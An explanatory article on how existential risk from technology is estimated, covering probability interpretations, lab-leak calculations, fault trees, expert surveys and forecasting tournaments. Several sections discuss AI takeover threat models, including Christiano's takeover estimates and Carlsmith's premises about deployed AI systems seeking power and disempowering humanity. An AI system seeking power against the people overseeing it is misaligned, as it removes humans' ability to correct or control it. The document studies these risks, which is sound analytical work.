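# Estimating existential risk from technology with and without probabilities

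## What a probability of existential catastrophe means

An existential catastrophe either wipes out humanity or leaves people alive but permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in 2002, and research on it deals mostly with dangers from technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. A worldwide disaster that humanity survives with its prospects intact is a global catastrophe, though according to *Extinction of the human species* that term has no single precise definition.

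Researchers often express existential risk as a number. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The estimate for AI alone is usually called "p(doom)", and public figures give very different values for it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Critics doubt that such numbers are very reliable, and some would rather describe the danger, or decide what to do about it, without probabilities. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because the numbers are often estimates of different things.

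### The outcome, the period and the precautions

Not every way humanity could end would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so only premature extinction can count. She also thinks it would not in itself be a catastrophe if humans evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for welfare. Some disasters that leave people alive could count too, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, or a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. To include these, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the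 value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the meaning of "large", and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. More possible events would destroy at least 50% of that value than at least 90%, so the lower threshold gives a higher probability even when the risks themselves are the same.

The threshold also determines what a researcher has to study. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, using the collapse of civilisation as their threshold. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum objected that most of the estimates give the chance of a war or an eruption but omit the chance that its aftermath would cross that threshold. Beard, Rowe and Fox concede some of the difficulty in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*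 (2020), noting that people use "existential catastrophe" both as a value judgement and as a neutral description.

For AI, the choice of outcome can more than double the estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction as existential catastrophes, and allows that disempowerment may come gradually, without a civilisation-scale disaster. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave separate probabilities for several such outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans, though not necessarily all, die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. Either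 of the last two figures could accurately be reported as his p(doom). Takeover accounts for only 11 of the 20 percentage points for most humans dying, so on his numbers a takeover has an even chance of leaving most people alive, at least for those ten years.

The period a probability covers matters as much. Ord's one in six covers a hundred years. In a 2022 Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, the US Congress required expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next thirty years. The Act defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction only, which excludes a permanent world dictatorship. If the yearly risk were constant, one in six over a century would be 1 − (5/6)^0.3, or about 5%, over thirty years. Christiano's ten-year period is harder to convert because it starts from an event whose date nobody knows.

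People easily lose these details when they quote estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Ord's 17% as the probability of human extinction by 2100, alongside a mean forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the prediction platform Metaculus, as of March 2026. Ord was estimating a wider set of outcomes over a longer period, so only part of the gap can reflect a difference of opinion.

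An estimate also depends on assumptions about what people will do to reduce the danger. Ord's figures allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make. He would have given substantially higher ones if he had assumed "business as usual", with concern and resources staying where they were. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thinks people will remove in time. Taken literally, that would make the business-as-usual figure about one in three. Beard and colleagues assume business as usual when they discuss other people's estimates, and suspect that this generally overstates the risk. Christiano put the probability of a takeover by the AI systems that humans themselves build at 15%, but at something like 50% if nobody tried to prevent one, and he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

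A survey question can include such an assumption in its wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard talk on the dangers of AI. They took a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Kestin and Soares say the added instruction may have raised the answers. But the audience had also chosen to attend the talk, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the wording.

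### Frequency and credence

Even with the question fixed, the word "probability" has more than one meaning. Traditionally, it means how often an event occurs in a long run of similar cases. For example, an insurer who says that 2% of the houses in a district flood each year has counted houses. This reading is harder to apply when there are few or no cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin that nobody ever tosses. If probability is simply observed frequency, this coin has no probability of landing heads, which is odd, since a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. If the coin is tossed only once, the frequency of heads must be either 0 or 1. Human extinction presents the same problem because it has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to observe further cases.

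One can borrow a frequency from other cases, called the reference class. Ord does this for natural dangers such as asteroids. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and in an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) he argued that the natural risk could not be as high as 1% per century, because humanity would then have had to survive 2,000 such risks in a row. The chance of that is 0.99^2000, about two in a billion. Those centuries are a poor guide to the risk from engineered viruses, because for nearly all of that time nobody could engineer a virus. Choosing a reference class is difficult even when data are plentiful. A man who wants to know his probability of living to 80 may also be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor. The frequency will differ between men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and none of the three is the single correct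 frequency for him.

On the other reading, a probability is a person's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, which philosophers call a credence or subjective probability. Credence can be defined in terms of betting. Your credence in an event is 0.3 if 30 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one pound if the event occurs. This definition works poorly for extinction, because the winner could never collect. Philosophers usually address this by asking which price you regard as fair, whether or not you bet.

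Credences are supposed to obey the rules of probability. If two outcomes exclude each other, your credence that one or the other will occur must equal the sum of your credences in each, or else a bookmaker could trade bets with you so that you lose whatever happens. This is a weak check on estimates, since both Yampolskiy's 99.99% and an estimate of 0.01% would pass it. Yet most of the numbers in this field are credences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Ord calls his figures personal estimates, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers take from them only the right order of magnitude. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, a professor of data science goes further and suggests reading Ord's figures as a ranking, with asteroids (one in a million)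 below climate change (one in a thousand) and both far below AI (one in ten).

A credence can express two sorts of uncertainty, which risk analysts call aleatory (randomness) and epistemic (ignorance). In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability that a coin will land heads. They say one half. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for *their* probability that it is heads. Most people hesitate, then say one half again. The first answer reflects the randomness of the toss, while the second reflects only their ignorance of a result that Spiegelhalter has already seen. Real dangers involve both sorts of uncertainty. Whether some laboratory worker catches an infection this year is largely random, but whether a given way of training AI produces systems that people can control presumably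 has an answer already, which research might uncover.

### From a prior to a decision

Suppose that a town lies below an earth dam. (The numbers here are invented.) Inspectors have examined 1,000 dams of the same type and found hidden leaks in 10. The town's engineer takes these dams as her reference class and starts from a 1% probability that her own dam leaks. This is her prior, the probability she holds before she considers evidence about this dam in particular. Then a sensor on the dam goes off. Such sensors go off at 90% of leaking dams and, falsely, at 5% of sound ones. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise the prior. She takes the probability of a leak together with an alarm, and divides it by the probability of an alarm from any cause:

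P(leak, given alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Among 1,000 dams, in other words, 9 leaking ones would set off the alarm, and so would about 50 sound ones.

To decide what to do, she needs the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a leak would cost the town $10 million, the expected loss was $100,000 before the alarm and is about $1.5 million after it. The alarm therefore makes a $300,000 repair worth buying, which it wasn't before.

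But the engineer might have counted only dams more than fifty years old, and found that 5% of those leak. The same alarm would then have raised her estimate to 49% instead of 15%. More evidence would shrink this gap. Three independent alarms would raise the lower prior to about 98% and the higher one to above 99%. Beard and colleagues observe that the exact prior matters little in most of science for this reason, but matters a great deal for existential risk, where evidence is sparse. Someone estimating the chance of extinction has little or no evidence with which to update a prior, and is also unsure which cases to count when setting one.

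Expected value explains why people argue over very small probabilities of existential catastrophe. When the possible loss is humanity's whole future, even a tiny reduction in its probability may be worth more than most other things one could do. Expected value also explains some confusion over the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that the word can mean either the probability of an unwanted event or that probability multiplied by the consequences.

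Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, which makes probabilities part of the definition. Anyone who rejects probabilities would need to define it in terms of value actually lost. Under that definition, nobody could be certain at the time that a catastrophe had happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may still fall.

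### Doing without probabilities

People who want to assess existential risk without probabilities may mean different things by that. Some still put numbers on uncertainty but use different mathematical rules. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends such tools to policymakers. In ordinary probability, a 30% chance of catastrophe implies a 70% chance of no catastrophe. With one of the alternatives, an analyst could put 30% of the weight of evidence behind catastrophe and 20% against it, and leave the remaining 50% uncommitted.

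Others describe what could happen and how, without giving likelihoods. Some only list endpoints such as collapse, disempowerment and extinction, while some futurists map several possible futures and what present decisions would lead to in each. Beard and colleagues consider such maps useful but insufficient, because somebody has to decide which dangers to work on first.

Another proposal is to make decisions by a rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the easiest case, which Baum gives, an action reduces a risk and has no downside, so it is worth taking however large or small the risk is. Someone can accept this kind of rule and still use probabilities to describe risks. For example, a minister might believe a 10% estimate and still choose by the worst case. So an argument against precise estimates is not by itself an argument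 for a precautionary rule, or vice versa.

Imprecise probabilities lie between the camps. An analyst who uses them keeps the theory except for the single number. She replaces 10% with a range, say 1 to 30%, or with a set of probability distributions that each obey the ordinary rules. She would buy the one-pound bet at a penny or less, sell it at 30 pence or more, and do neither at prices in between.

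Critics of the existing numbers also differ in how much they reject. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist, and they propose better methods. The frequentist Richard von Mises held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning, an objection that better methods could not answer. The economist Frank Knight's idea of an uncertainty to which no well-founded probability attaches supports a similar objection. It is often hard to tell which objection a critic is making. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger from AI at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He may have meant that current estimates are poor, or that no one will ever be able to do more than guess.

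## Calculating a probability from records and causal chains

Some estimates of existential risk start from counts of past events, such as craters, laboratory accidents or political crises. The analyst then needs a model to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. She can assume that very large events follow the same pattern as small ones, or split the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Both methods take few resources and are easy to follow, but Beard and colleagues rate such simple models low for rigour.

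### From small events to large ones

The simplest calculation is to divide the number of past events by the number of years on record, but this needs a long record. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. The chance of no hits in a hundred years is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so someone with a century of data would probably have recorded no hits and might put the risk too low. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, suggests also using near misses, since asteroids that pass close to the Earth are evidence of how often one will strike.

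Asteroids are about the best case for this method. Craters preserve a very long record of impacts, telescopes provide a separate count of the objects that could still hit us, and the rate hardly depends on what people do. This evidence gives a fairly solid probability that an object of a given size will strike, but the probability of extinction also depends on whether people would manage to deflect it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

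With man-made dangers there is usually no large event to count, so analysts fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. titotal tries this with over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a fifty-year period. The deaths follow a power law, a straight line on a log-log plot, so every tenfold rise in the death toll cuts the share of attacks at least that deadly by the same factor. Extended to the whole human race, the line gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation crosses seven more. A slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the slope varied a lot even within the fifty years.

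An invented example shows how such errors grow. If the share of attacks killing more than x people is x^−0.5, then 1 attack in 100 kills more than 10,000 people, and about 1 in 70,000 kills more than 5 billion. If the exponent is actually −0.6, the shares are 1 in 250 and 1 in 660,000. The two curves differ by a factor of 2.5 at 10,000 deaths, where there might be data, and by a factor of 9 at 5 billion, where there are none.

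The type of curve can matter even more. Researchers have used power laws for deaths from biological weapons and for solar flares, but an exponential curve for deaths in influenza pandemics. On an exponential curve, every additional million deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, so the estimated probability of the largest disasters is practically zero. A power law can have a heavy tail, in which extreme events are common enough to dominate the average.

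Even a curve that fits well describes only the period that the data come from. Laboratory safety has generally improved, so old accidents may overstate today's risk. David Manheim, who reviewed estimates for natural pandemics, suspects that the historical record understates today's pandemic risk because of air travel, megacities and factory farming. Experts also interpret the same record differently. Many volcanologists consider a widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions pessimistic. A researcher named Love compared his own estimate for extreme solar storms with a colleague's and could conclude only that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

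### What survivors cannot see

The record also cannot include an asteroid impact or eruption that killed off our ancestors, because we would not be here to count it. If a thousand inhabited planets each had a 10% chance of extinction every century, about 120 would still have inhabitants after twenty centuries, and historians on all 120 would report no extinctions. Historians on a perfectly safe planet would report the same. Researchers call this effect the "anthropic shadow", and it can also hide lesser disasters that would have prevented humans from evolving.

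This is a problem for Ord's argument that natural dangers must be small because humanity has survived them for 2,000 centuries, since only a species that survived could make that argument. Survival could still be evidence of safety, though. If we add a thousand safe planets to the thousand dangerous ones, about 1,120 planets are still inhabited after twenty centuries, and 1,000 of them are safe. If you can treat your planet as a random one of these, it has about a 90% chance of being safe, but whether you can is disputed.

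Analysts can avoid part of the problem by using records that don't depend on our survival, such as the craters on the Moon. Most estimates ignore the problem, according to Beard and colleagues. One exception is the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's estimate of the danger from particle physics experiments. Manheim concluded that such selection effects leave considerable uncertainty about what past pandemics imply for the present risk.

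### Multiplying along a chain

Where nothing similar has ever happened, the analyst can look for a sequence of steps that would lead to the catastrophe. If it requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Martin Hellman, for example, multiplied four factors to estimate the probability that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. There is some historical evidence on how often crises occur, but no crisis has yet ended in nuclear war, so the later factors require judgement. Hellman said he chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". His estimate covers only wars that begin with such a crisis.

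The dispute over influenza research tests the method better, because both sides used the same chain. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 kills around 60% of people with known infections, but it doesn't pass easily from person to person. Fouchier and others defended such experiments as a way to prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that a virus would escape and start one. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such research.

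*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by the infectious disease experts Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), gives a sample calculation of the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus and the infection spreads out of control. Accident reports from US laboratories listed 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level), or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. The chance that such an infection would spread out of control was 5 to 60% in a simulation and some simpler models. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

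Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated how many people a pandemic could kill. They considered fatality rates from 1 to 60%, and influenza pandemics have infected 24 to 38% of the world's population. With 7 billion people, that makes about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (Their article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, which doesn't match the inputs.) They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory does such work.

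Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident reports and got between 2.5 × 10^−13 and 3 × 10^−12 per worker per year. Ten people had access to his facility, so he expected an escape less than once in 33 billion years. Per laboratory, his answer is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The difference comes from eight changes to the inputs:

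| Fouchier's change | His grounds | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 infection on record, instead of 4 | None of the 4 involved a virus | 4 |
| 10 workers, instead of an average of 34 | Access to his facility | 3.4 |
| Safer equipment and procedures | Airtight cabinets, trained staff working in pairs; he assumed the size of the effect | 10 |
| Vaccinated workers | 65% efficacy | 2.9 |
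| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 80% efficacy | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | Vaccine and drugs; he assumed the size of the effect | 100 |
| Quarantine | At most one contact, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Less contagious virus | It is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for most of the gap between the two estimates. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

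In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to almost every row. Fouchier had dropped the bacterial infections but kept the years worked in bacterial laboratories. He had also treated zero infections in n years as proof that the rate is below 1/n. A true rate of 3/n would still produce no infections about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends to 3/n. For his own 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% he was trying to correct. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought he was counting the protection from vaccines and drugs twice, since many of the workers in the accident reports would already have had it. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

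Multiplying the safeguards' risk reductions together is also a mistake if the safeguards can all fail at once. Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure, and in many past infections nobody did. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as it would have without any precautions. Then even perfect measures against the other nine reduce the risk only tenfold, whereas Fouchier's two factors of 100 imply a ten-thousandfold reduction. Some accidents also bypass the safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated.

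Fouchier called his factors conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby seem right that they understate the risk. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that SARS viruses alone have escaped from laboratories at least five times in two decades. Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate stays closer to the records, but it applies an accident rate from ordinary laboratories to an unusually careful one, which they listed as one reason it might be too high. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels.

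The US government commissioned a much longer calculation from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered 1,021 pages in 2016. Undark reports that Gryphon expected an accidental infection in a US influenza or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, each with a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Together these figures imply one pandemic roughly every 750 to 2,100 years. But Gryphon's analysts questioned whether anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately. Data on human error were sparse, and the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking laboratory accidents. The risk analyst Baruch Fischhoff found the work conscientious but "essentially unauditable" because of its length and complexity.

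A chain for accidents also omits other routes to the same disaster, such as theft. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) takes a range of 0.002 to 0.1% a year for accidents in the United States from Gryphon's report. It doubles the range because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk, then multiplies by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. This gives 0.016 to 0.8% a year for the world.

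Small yearly risks add up across laboratories and over time. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that fourteen laboratories were working on modified bird flu viruses of this kind in 2017. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's range held for each of them, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%. This is only the probability of a pandemic, and there are no records for calculating the chance that one becomes an existential catastrophe.

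### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree is a causal chain with branches. Engineers invented it to study how systems fail. The analyst writes the failure at the top and its possible causes below, joining them with an "and" gate if all of them must happen and an "or" gate if one is enough. She then does the same for each cause. She multiplies the probabilities at an "and" gate and, if they are small, adds them at an "or" gate.

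In a fault tree for an invented laboratory, the yearly chance of an infection is 0.2% and one infection in ten spreads, which contributes 0.02% to the yearly risk. The yearly chance that thieves steal the virus is 0.01%, and half of them would release it, which contributes another 0.005%. The total is 0.025% a year. The tree also helps people decide what to fix. Halving the number of infections would remove 40% of the total risk, while halving the number of thefts would remove 10%. Researchers have used fault trees to study nuclear war and AI safety.

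Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer when the causes are connected, as with the safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory. Suppose a building has two alarms, each of which is out of order 1.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.015² of the time, or about 1 time in 4,400. But if they share a power supply, and power outages cause a third of each alarm's failures, both are out about 1 time in 200, over twenty times as often.

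A Bayesian network can represent the alarms' shared power supply as a node with arrows leading to both alarms. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When the analyst learns something new, she uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities across the network. For instance, if one alarm turns out to be dead, the probability that the other is dead rises from 1.5% to 34%.

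The drawback of Bayesian networks is the number of inputs they need. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Where evidence is sparse, many of these will be guesses. Beard and colleagues thought Bayesian networks very promising, but in 2020 they knew of no one who had applied one directly to existential risk. A tree or a network also can't include a cause that nobody has thought of.

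### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first circulated in 2021 and came out as a paper in 2022. It concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

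1. Such systems become feasible to build (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power in this way, with serious effects (65%).
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

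Each premise assumes the ones before it. The product is 5.1%.

No single factor looks extreme, and few people could justify choosing 40% over 50%. But lowering every factor by 0.1 reduces the product to 1.6%, and raising every factor by 0.1 (with the last capped at 1) increases it to 13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing which factors he had changed. His original numbers are also dated. The first premise left a 35% chance that such systems would not be feasible by 2070. Anyone who is now certain they will be feasible by then, and keeps his other factors, gets 7.9%.

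Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and supply their own factors. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, but their answers varied widely, and a few were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his argument into an interactive diagram with about 150 elements, in which users can enter their own values.

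One reason to reject it is that the six premises describe only one route. They exclude a war that people fight with AI weapons, or a dictatorship that obedient AI helps keep in power. So the 5% is not Carlsmith's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in general, even if all his factors are right.

Another complaint is that long chains make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go up. If Silver had kept 50% for the first stage and used 80% for the other five, he would have got 16%. Someone filling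 in Carlsmith's premises can make the same mistake by picturing premise 5 in the world as it is now, rather than in a world where people have already deployed AI systems that seek power, despite everything they knew about the danger.

The reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities does not itself bias the estimate. Any probability equals the product of the right conditional probabilities, however many steps there are, and things that require many steps are less likely than things that require one. titotal notes that anyone who ignored the stages would have overestimated the chances of earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain. Errors arise when people fail to imagine the earlier steps as having happened, or hesitate to write 98% where 98% is correct. One can check for these errors by also estimating the whole probability directly, or by merging steps, and seeing whether the answer changes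 much.

Some sceptics of AI risk distrust chains for the opposite reason. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common objection that the arguments for AI risk are "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive" and that such arguments often fail in unexpected ways. On this view even 5% may be too high, since a story with many plausible steps sounds more convincing than it is.

### Averages of uncertain products

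Carlsmith's main calculation uses a single number for each premise. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) examines the effect of uncertainty in those numbers. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk to estimate the probability of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that advanced AI gets built. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, and their product is 18.7%. The average answer to a direct question about the likelihood of the catastrophe was 23.2%. The product is lower than the direct estimate, as critics of long chains would predict. The gap isn't large, but averages may hide bigger gaps in individual answers.

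Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave a headline estimate of 1.6%.

A chain of two steps shows why most of the products are low. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and you think the two are equally likely. The four equally likely combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are low because a single low factor is enough to make the product low. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%. With six such steps, the median is only 0.07% and the mean is 1.6%.

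The mean is the right choice for someone who wants a single probability. In 400 hypothetical worlds, 100 for each combination, the catastrophe happens in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or 25%, even though the risk was 9% or less in three quarters of the worlds. So Bates may well be right that the risk is probably under 3%, but that doesn't justify betting at odds of 3% or less. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that very low values pull down sharply. The ordinary mean of the simulated products was about 9.6%.

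The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated, so it may combine a pessimist's answer on one step with an optimist's on the next. But a person who expects AI to be hard to control will probably also expect it to be hard to stop. In the two-step example, if both factors are always low together or high together, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%.

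The spread of the products is still useful for deciding what to study. If the risk is either very low or very high, a middling estimate suits neither case, and finding out which one we are in would be very useful. Bates found that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. The self-described experts in the survey put the chance of failure at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and this step accounted for most of the difference between their overall estimates.

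## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for a probability

Bates asked people about the steps of a causal chain. Researchers can also ask for the probability of the whole catastrophe. This requires no records of past events and no agreed list of steps. Getting probabilities from people's judgement is called elicitation. The answers are credences, and the final figure depends on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

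### From many answers to one figure

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, and asked whether experts' estimates were too high for the same reason. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts but had no data on how much smaller. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, conceded in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

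Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The institute's three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. A panelist who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 20% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%. The institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it.

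After collecting the first answers, researchers may let participants exchange reasons and revise. In a Delphi study, participants do this anonymously over several rounds, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts. In each round the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw those of their peers, and could change their own. This process can remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

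Finally, an analyst has to combine the answers into one figure. In an invented example, five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum divided by five. For the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. The table shows the results and how they change if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

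| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 60% | 2% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead | 2% | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| Highest answer is 90% instead | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The geometric mean, which Bates used for the headline estimate, falls by three quarters when the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other four experts answered. Neither change affects the median.

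If you think one of the five experts is right but have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean of theirs. If all five instead learn of a test result that triples their odds, the geometric mean of their odds triples too, so the analyst gets the same result by combining the answers before or after the test. The mean of the probabilities lacks this property. Most of the studies below report medians, which one careless answer can't move far, but a median may not show that a sizeable minority think the danger is grave.

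### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Between June and October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, over four stages. Each team summarised its main arguments, and there were prizes for good explanations.

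The institute couldn't reward accuracy about 2100 because nobody will know the outcome for decades. For dates after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers got the highest scores. People who are good at this also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts, though nobody knows whether that extends to long-range ones.

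Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

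The institute counted the second outcome as extinction. The AI experts' figure for 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', but it comes from only 29 people. The median for extinction from any cause was 6% among all the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

Expecting advanced AI to arrive later doesn't seem to fully explain the superforecasters' lower estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from 0.225%, and the experts' median was still six times as high, at 6%, up from 2%. The increases may be misleading. As Hadshar quotes it, the new question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause, and the two groups had also given 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause.

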